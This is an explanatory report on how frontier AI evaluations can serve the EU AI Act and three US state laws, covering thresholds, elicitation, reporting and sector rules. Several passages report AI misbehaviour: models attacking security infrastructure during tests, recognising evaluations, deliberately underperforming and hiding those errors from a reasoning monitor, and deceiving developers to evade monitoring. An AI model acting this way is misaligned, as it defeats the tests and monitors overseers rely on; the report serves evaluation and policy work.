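# Designing AI model evaluations that satisfy several regulators and still measure risk

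## Model evaluations, the regulators that use them, and what makes one a formality

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, run to inform a decision about the model. Developers test their own models, and government institutes and specialist companies test them too. Regulators are most interested in tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which laws usually identify by the amount of computation used to train them. Evaluators look for abilities that could contribute to a disaster, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or hacking into well-defended computers without human guidance.

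Developers began this testing voluntarily. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require them to assess and report on the gravest risks from their models, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, according to a comparison of the four laws by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. A company that offers one model in all these places must answer to each authority about it. This raises the questions of whether one programme of tests and records can serve all four laws, and whether complying crowds out work that would do more for safety.

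### A break-in on a simulated network

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a hacking exercise called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company's computer network. The attacker has to get from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average across all ten. The model also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, but each puzzle tests one skill in isolation. A real attack chains together dozens of steps across many machines, and the puzzles don't measure whether a model can do that.

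To inform a decision, a score like this needs a threshold at which some action is required. On a test of dangerous ability, a high score is bad. Suppose a developer had decided beforehand that a model needs extra safeguards before release if it takes over the network in at least half of its attempts. Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10, would fall below that threshold. A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) with the same product name, and it succeeded in 6 of 10, so it would have needed the safeguards. If the threshold had been a single complete run, the earlier version would already have met it. A usable threshold therefore specifies the version of the model, the number of attempts, and how much computing the model may use on each.

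### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released its model GPT-6 Astra, includes three kinds of test. One kind, the capability test, measures what a model can do at its best. Astra scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks.

A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, calls these tendencies "propensities". OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the security infrastructure around them, to see whether a model would attack those targets instead of doing its task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra tried in none.

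A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections hold against someone trying to bypass them. OpenAI used a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden help. These jailbreaks sought help with hacking, and Astra refused 91.5% of them while Sol refused 59%.

None of these figures can substitute for another. A model with a perfect score on ExploitBench may still refuse every criminal who asks for help, and a model that behaves well when left alone may misbehave when given a clever prompt. Refusing dangerous requests also makes a model look less capable than it is, unless the testers correct for refusals or use a version without the refusal training.

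It also matters whether the tester has the bare model or a product built on it. A product can be safer than the model inside it because it filters requests, or more dangerous because it adds tools or access to other systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, gives jailbreak results for the model alone, without the separate filters that screen customers' requests. Its results for users under 18 come from tests with the age protections switched on. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code through which developers can show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Its safety and security chapter covers models, not the systems built on them, but developers who follow it must still consider the software into which others may integrate the model and the computing power available when it runs.

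### Why regulators ask developers to test

Regulators depend on developers for evidence because nobody else has the necessary access. Developers know what data went into training, what safety problems arose and how the model did on internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this stays undisclosed. They also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. An outside laboratory cannot build its own copy to check because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Regulators need evidence they can check, since developers also have a reason to test lightly: delaying a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

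CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties that the EU places on providers of the most advanced models, starting with model evaluations. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections since 2 August 2026. The American state laws rely more on publication. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit from 2028, but as METR reads the statute, the auditor has to check only whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe.

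An auditor can tell from the files that a test took place, but it is much harder to tell whether the test could have revealed a danger, because that requires examining the reasoning that connects a score to a decision.

### From score to decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks that reasoning into four steps. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, try to get the model to do them, and, if it can, take some action such as withholding the model. The Code of Practice has a similar sequence. Developers identify each risk, analyse it and judge whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add protections and assess again. At Amazon, senior leaders review the safeguard tests as part of a "go/no-go decision", according to the company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

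Every step depends on an assumption. The first is that the evaluators have thought of the threats that matter. Barnett and Thiergart believe developers may be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people, with help from experts in each field. They are much more doubtful about harm that a model causes on its own, because a model may find ways to cause harm that humans miss.

The proxy task must also test an ability the model needs to cause the harm. If a model could cause the same harm without that ability, failure on the proxy proves little. OpenAI worries that a model could help a novice create a known biological threat, and its proxies include 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology. The threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%, so it evidently answers such questions better than most virologists. To conclude that it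 could help a novice, we must also assume that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main things holding novices back, which OpenAI presents as a hypothesis.

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. On another set of 60 questions, about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, the threshold was 80% and Astra scored 63.33%. But it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%. Martino Lena describes the treatment of refusals as a choice about which error to prefer, overstating an ability or missing it, and objects that the system card does not distinguish this choice from a purely technical step. OpenAI made the cautious choice, but a developer that made the other could have reported a score well below the threshold from the same answers.

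Someone must then turn the scores into a claim about risk. OpenAI's safety policy rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for instance, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out for Astra. By September, its experts had seen the model break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system, and OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Irregular, an outside security company, also tested the model. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found a meaningful risk to real systems, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two companies may simply have used different targets, but the rating also depends heavily on how "many" and "hardened" are interpreted, which test scores cannot determine.

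The step from a risk claim to a decision is the least developed part. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies rely on capability thresholds to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that they often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents call for. It is also unclear how to combine the results of separate tests. Results on three of OpenAI's four tests of whether a model could help novices exceeded their thresholds, and the company applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution. There is no agreed rule for what it should have done if only one result had exceeded its threshold.

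Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and halt development if the justifications fall short. They say nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for models that act on their own, so enforcing the halt would probably stop frontier development altogether. Requiring only disclosure would be far easier, since a developer can write the assumption next to each score and the regulator then knows what to question.

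### When a test is a formality

A test is a formality, or what critics call checkbox theater, if it meets a requirement but no plausible result would change a decision. Evaluators can check for this only before the test, by trying to name a result that would change a release, a safeguard or a plan. If nobody can name one, the test is a formality, however difficult or expensive it is.

The change can be less drastic than cancelling a release. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also lists reducing a system's autonomy, sending cases to human review and rolling back an update among the decisions that tests inform. Many developers' safety policies already include what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments", rules that require certain protections if a model shows a certain ability. OpenAI's tests for Critical hacking ability meet the criterion. The company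 had defined the threshold in advance, and when Astra appeared to be near it, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

An evaluation can become a formality when only one result is plausible. OpenAI retired two older hacking tests because they had become saturated, meaning that recent models score so close to the top that the test no longer separates them. ExploitBench is nearly saturated too, since Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. Astra may also have remembered some of the answers. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and got in through that one. OpenAI responded by building a new test set from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. An old, easy test may still be useful as a check, because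 a sudden low score from a frontier model suggests that the set-up is broken or the model is holding back.

A developer can abuse this criterion by naming a result so extreme that it will never occur, or by naming a realistic one and then ignoring it. Someone who did not design the test should therefore judge whether the result is plausible, and the record should show who has to act on it. Open-ended red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and look for any weakness, needs a looser criterion because nobody can set a score in advance. A team can still name the kind of finding that would delay a release, such as a single prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards.

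It is sometimes unclear whether an evaluation was a formality. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on evidence that Astra behaves better. Unless OpenAI had in mind a worse result that would have stopped the release, the tests were a formality for that decision. They may still have affected its plans, since OpenAI says it is investigating the trend and that developers need auditing methods that do not depend on reading a model's reasoning.

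### Wrong tests, bent results and displaced work

An evaluation programme with no formalities can still fail if it tests the wrong thing. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, discusses the finding that automated attackers uncover more weaknesses than human attackers on standard safety benchmarks. A benchmark covers only the harms its developers listed in advance, so neither kind of attacker can find others. Gaikwad found that non-English prompts to a current open-weight model, which anybody can download, produced harms that English benchmarks had missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar gap. Models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

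Even when a test is the right one, developers can distort its result by making little effort to elicit the model's capabilities or by choosing the threshold after seeing the score. A model can also distort the result if it recognises that it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so many signs of this recognition in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform when instructed to, but not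 that it tends to do so otherwise. Still, that ability makes a low score on a dangerous-capability test weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks the capability.

Displacement is the loss of useful safety work because people, time or attention went to compliance. Detecting it requires finding out what the same staff would otherwise have done, because the tests themselves may all be sound and honestly reported. Displacement is only loosely related to whether a test is a formality. An empty test that takes an afternoon displaces much less than a good one that a team must repeat and write up separately for four authorities, which could take weeks from the engineers who fix what the tests find. The Code of Practice lets developers reuse earlier assessments that still fit the model's risks, which limits repetition under the Code but not between the Code and the state laws.

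## List what the frontier AI laws require

Four laws now bind developers of frontier models: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and so are most of the US federal government's arrangements for testing models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison from a Washington think tank, finds that these regimes largely agree on procedure. Developers must write down how they manage severe risks, assess each model, reduce the risks they find and publish at least part of the result. The regimes differ on which models and risks they cover and on how much harm counts.

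### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for models concern "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The rules generally apply to a model if its developer offers it in the EU and its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. METR notes that the EU's AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it.

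Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act gives almost no detail about how to do this, so most of the practical requirements are in the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta, which has not, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

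CSET says that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators take adherence to the Code as showing compliance with the Act. But the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office could still find a signatory in breach.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them for new models in August 2026, and will gain it in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

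Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control over a model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy group ALLAI, gives examples ranging from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. For each risk they identify, signatories write scenarios of how the harm could happen.

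Signatories then run model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code lists methods such as question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to catch behaviour that nobody predicted. Signatories carry out the full assessment at least before release. During development, they also run lighter, often automated tests at trigger points they choose themselves, such as a certain amount of training computation.

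To judge the results, a signatory defines "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of capability at which the risk changes. For the four named risks, the tiers must be measurable and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The signatory therefore always knows which further test result would call for stronger protections. This helps keep the tests from becoming a formality, provided the model could plausibly reach the next tier. The signatory must also leave a safety margin in case its tests understated the model's capabilities, the model improves after the assessment or somebody gets round the safeguards. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Code does not define "acceptable", so each signatory proposes and justifies its own criteria.

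The justification goes into the Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. In the report, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The developer also includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks, the elicitation and scoring methods, and, where possible, a comparison with human performance.

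It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the developer must supply more if the Office asks. Officials can use these samples to spot problems that they couldn't see from a score alone. For example, if the model refuses to answer in three of the five, an official will know to ask how the developer scored refusals.

A developer normally updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It must also update the report when something seriously undermines the justification for release, such as a large improvement in evaluation methods. A test that met the standard at release may therefore not meet it a year later.

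### Appendix 3: standards for an evaluation

Appendix 3 of the Code sets technical standards for the full evaluations, including standards for elicitation. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers' practices by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, summarises the elicitation requirement. Developers must use methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. Their elicitation effort must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model and the way users are expected to use it.

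The examples in the appendix include giving the model more computing time, better prompts, additional tools, fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many steps). How much of this a developer needs depends on the threat. Testing with prompts alone will understate the danger if the likely attackers have the skill to retrain the model, and a ten-minute test will understate it if customers will run the model for hours inside a coding tool.

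A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. The Future of Life Institute cites results from CBRN tests under a rule called pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated break-in on AISI's network exercise 30% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so it would score about 83% under pass@5. That figure is more relevant for an attacker who can try repeatedly without getting caught, but it would overstate the danger from an attacker who gets only one chance.

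Under the appendix, as METR summarises it, evaluators should have adequate access to the model, which may include its internal activations, its written reasoning and a "helpful-only" version that has minimal safeguards and seldom refuses. They should also have relevant information, such as the system prompt, details of the training data and earlier test results, and enough computing power, staff and engineering support. The appendix recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Similar standards apply to the independent outside evaluators whom signatories normally have to involve.

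A model can change a good deal in twenty business days, as Mythos Preview did between AISI's two tests. A developer that keeps training during the test period may end up with careful results for a version it never releases.

Apart from those 20 days, most of these standards depend on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". The developer first decides what these words mean, and the AI Office can disagree. This flexibility is useful when methods change every few months, but a developer cannot be sure in advance that its tests are good enough.

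### The three state laws

California's frontier AI law, *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, including any operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

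The law is about "catastrophic risk", a narrower term than the EU's systemic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
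- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, acts on test results, uses outside assessors and manages risks from its own internal use of its models. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test, so a developer must run a specific test only if its framework promises to. This gives developers an incentive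 to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate than precise ones. The Code limits this problem by setting minimum standards for the tests.

A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report, which can be a system card, summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, usually every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might well violate this rule if it publicised a reassuring score knowing it had barely tried to elicit the capability.

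Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter transparency report, without the risk assessments, and must report incidents. But the civil penalties in the California and New York laws apply only to large developers.

New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to a legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act copies California's thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects. Both states require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that publishes a single framework must also follow in California any detail it adds for New York.

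Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement covers ownership and contact details, so it doesn't affect testing. The office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, so New York could require more without another vote in the legislature. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

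Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. This law, too, follows California's closely, but it adds a yearly outside audit from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later. The clause on transparency reports has no such delay, so a large developer that releases a model in 2027 apparently must summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. The cautious course is to publish the report from 2027 and base it on the framework California already requires. The summaries must also be machine-readable.

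*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because frontier developers operate in these states as well as nationwide. That fairly describes the thresholds and the risks, which are identical, but the filings and deadlines vary.

### The four laws side by side

The table gives the main duties of large developers, with the EU column following the Code.

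| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Act binding; Code voluntary | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| **Coverage** | More than 10^25 FLOP; AI Office can exempt or add models | More than 10^26 FLOP; revenue above $500 million for most duties | Same as California | Same as California |
| **Risks** | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks the developer identifies | CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, evasion of control | Same as California | Same as California |
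| **Harm** | Significant large-scale impact, with no fixed number of victims | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same as California | Same as California |
| **Documents** | Framework, Model Report and updates, incident reports | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries, incident reports | California's list, plus a disclosure statement every two years | California's list, plus a yearly disclosure statement and, from 2028, an audit report |
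| **Who sees them** | AI Office sees the framework and Model Report in full; public sees summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk | Public sees the framework and transparency report, with redactions; Office of Emergency Services sees the rest | Public as in California; office in the Department of Financial Services sees the rest | Public as in California, plus a redacted audit report; state emergency agency sees the rest, and the attorney general also gets incident reports |
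| **Incident deadlines** | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| **Start** | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 for new models and 2 August 2027 for existing ones | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

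The CSIS comparison gets some details wrong. It dates SB 53 from January 2027, a year late, and gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, where the statute sets 72 hours. It also lists only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 as above 10^26 FLOP. That list relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, so it is a poor guide to who is covered now.

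The laws differ in what they count as an incident, as well as in their reporting deadlines. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and nobody gets hurt, the Code gives the developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The state laws require no report, because they count theft of the weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury.

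If a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the three states require a report even if no harm follows. The Code has no equivalent category, but the developer would have to report the event if, for example, the model had copied its own weights to an outside server.

The state laws exempt deception from reporting if it occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Read literally, the exemption doesn't cover a test designed for something else. If a model tampers with its monitor during an ordinary hacking test, the developer may therefore have to report the incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. Evaluation teams need a way to pass such findings to the company's lawyers within a day or so.

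### Two developers

For example, a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue might plan to release its first large model in February 2027, in the EU and in all three states. Training took 4×10^25 FLOP, four times the EU threshold, so all the duties in Article 55 apply unless the AI Office exempts the model. If the company has signed the Code, it must approve its framework internally within four weeks of notifying the European Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It also assesses the four named risks and any others it identifies, gives its evaluators their 20 business days, and delivers a Model Report.

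The company has no obligations under the state laws. Its model took only 40% of the computation needed to count as a frontier model, and the company's revenue matters only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. Later training also counts toward the threshold, so if the company uses more than another 6×10^25 FLOP to improve the same model, the total passes 10^26 and the state laws begin to apply. The company therefore needs to keep a running total of computation for each model, including work done after release.

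A second developer has the same revenue and the same plans, but its model took 3×10^26 FLOP to train. All four laws apply because this is 30 times the EU threshold and three times the states' threshold. Besides everything the first developer does for the EU, it must file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois and publish a framework on its website detailed enough for New York. It must also publish a transparency report with machine-readable summaries and regularly send each of the three states a summary of any assessments of risk from internal use.

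The second developer must prepare many more filings but test hardly any new subjects, because the EU already requires tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control. If its revenue had been $400 million, it would still be a frontier developer, but the states would require only the short transparency report and incident reports. Its EU duties do not depend on the $500 million threshold.

### Which differences change the tests

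Harmful manipulation is the clearest difference, since it appears only in the EU's list. Evaluators have to test whether a model can change what people believe or do in harmful ways, which tests of hacking or virology can't measure. A developer that stays out of the EU has no duty under the three state laws to run such tests.

The laws also differ on hacking. The Code covers "cyber offence" in general, including help for a human attacker, while the state definition covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. AISI's network exercise is relevant to both because the model works alone. An experiment that measures how much a model speeds up human hackers is relevant mainly to the EU.

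For weapons, the states exclude information available elsewhere, so a test needs to consider whether someone could have found the model's answers in a textbook. Showing that the model answers dangerous questions correctly doesn't establish this. Comparing people who use the model with people who have web access but no AI model would help, and the human uplift studies listed in the Code can include this comparison. The same study could then serve all four laws.

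The rules on internal use mainly affect when a developer tests. Under the state laws, a framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company, and how it handles the risk that the model evades oversight during internal use. A developer that starts testing only when release approaches will have no assessment to review when it makes that decision. The lighter tests that the Code requires during development could supply some of the evidence, if the developer runs them before employees start relying on the model.

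The definitions of harm affect the conclusions developers draw from tests more than the tests themselves. No evaluation counts deaths, so developers apply the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion afterwards, when they argue from a score to a conclusion about risk. For example, a model capable of manipulating voters on a large scale could pose a systemic risk in the EU without posing a catastrophic risk in any of the three states, even if everyone agrees on the test results.

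The other differences affect only the paperwork, such as the disclosure statements, the machine-readable format, the recipients and how long records must be kept. Meeting these requirements can take a lot of staff time, but developers don't have to run another test.

### Federal testing and attempts to override the states

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess models before release, with a focus on national security. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), that access can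 begin up to 30 days before release.

The government has also used binding powers. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked people who are not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's analysis treats the overall arrangement as a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. A company deciding whether to offer early access has to consider that episode. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so the company can't plan its tests around the government's criteria.

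Companies made further voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

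The administration has tried to limit or override the state laws. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 and dropped it. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended directing some federal funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law with light requirements that would override the state laws. Congress had not passed one by June 2026, when the CSIS analysis ends.

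If Congress acts, developers may not have to change their tests much. CSIS reports that the core elements of the state laws are already inspiring a possible federal bill, and those laws resemble what leading developers were doing voluntarily. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York may also let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. In Illinois, a developer that follows a designated federal rule can count as complying with the whole Act, but only if that rule also requires comparable outside audits.

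## Add the rules for particular sectors and uses

The frontier laws deal with disasters. A hospital, bank or employer that buys a product built on a frontier model also needs to know whether the product works well enough for the people it affects. Separate rules govern that, and they apply mainly to the product and its use, not to the model. Meeting them usually takes add-on tests (tests that only one law, sector or use requires).

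### What a general test leaves out

A model's score is an average over the cases its testers chose. Suppose a model estimates loan applicants' incomes from their bank statements and gets 3% of the incomes wrong in the developer's test. If 10% of the applicants in that test are self-employed and all the errors are in their cases, the model is wrong about 30% of self-employed applicants. If half of a lender's applicants were self-employed, it would see errors in 15% of applications, five times the developer's figure. New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools compare results between groups of job applicants for a similar reason.

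The risk also depends on the lender's workflow. An error does little harm if a loan officer checks every estimate against the statement, but much more if the estimate triggers an automatic refusal. The officer may also stop checking after a few hundred correct estimates, or the lender's software may cut off long statements before they reach the model. The model's developer can't test for any of this without knowing how the lender works. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) warns banks that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if they misuse it.

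*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) gives a rough idea of how much of the EU's requirements lies outside the model. It breaks the requirements into individual checks and records whether each one concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. Of the seven checks for robustness and safety, only one concerns the model itself, and it covers whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. None of the seven checks for human oversight concerns the model. Buscemi and colleagues accept that other people could divide the requirements differently, but a developer's test results would still cover only a small part of them.

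### The EU's high-risk rules

The AI Act also has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, separate from its rules on systemic risk. High-risk systems include AI for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The amount of computation used in training doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, so a system that ranks job applicants can qualify even if its model is small, and one that uses a frontier model to draft marketing emails generally doesn't.

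Articles 9 to 15 require the following evidence:

- **Article 9:** a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life, with tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance for the intended purpose
- **Article 10:** data that suit the purpose and the setting, and an examination of them for possible biases
- **Articles 11 and 12:** technical documentation and automatic logs
- **Article 13:** instructions that tell the user how accurate the system is and where it fails
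- **Article 14:** a design that lets a person understand the system, override it and stop it
- **Article 15:** "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

These duties were to begin in August 2026, and many guides still give that date. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

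Article 9 requires companies to set thresholds in advance, so they can't choose a pass mark after seeing the score, but the Act doesn't specify what the pass mark should be. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) proposes that companies declare each threshold, justify it and store it with the result. It tests for bias by changing only a demographic detail about the person in a request and comparing eight measurable features of the answers. In two business systems, its automated checks found everything that a manual expert audit had found, with about 75% less labour. This is good evidence that software can take over repetitive checking, although two systems are a small sample and the result doesn't show that the declared thresholds were right.

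Paul and Nandy also describe how a system can get worse without any change to its model. In their illustration, a chatbot used in assessing creditworthiness looks up documents before it answers. Three weeks after the official assessment, the company rebuilds the index of documents, and the rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9%. The Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", and Paul and Nandy argue that rebuilding an index wouldn't clearly count as one. The duty to manage risk continuously still applies, but the company will notice the problem only if it reruns its tests when the documents change.

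### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker must state this intended use and provide evidence to support it. For many products, the maker must show that the product is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. Relevant evidence includes accuracy on patients who were not in the training data, results for different groups of patients, and tests with the people who will operate the device. The FDA has no intended use to review for a general model with no stated medical purpose, so it reviews the medical products that companies build with the model.

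Since 2016, US law has excluded certain software that supports health professionals' decisions from FDA review as a medical device. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to independently check the basis for each recommendation. Whether a company shows the sources behind its software's recommendations can therefore affect whether the software needs FDA review.

AI products change more often than most medical devices, and a new review for every significant update would be slow. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve planned changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the company specifies the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one and what results the new version must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. If a later version passes the agreed tests, the company can release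 it without another submission. The company can't use the plan to give the device a new medical purpose.

This works well for changes that the company controls, such as retraining on data from more hospitals. A plan is harder to write for a product that runs on somebody else's general model, because the company may not know what the next version will change. Under the AI Act, changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment also don't count as substantial modifications, so much of the same plan could be useful in the EU.

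### Banks and their models

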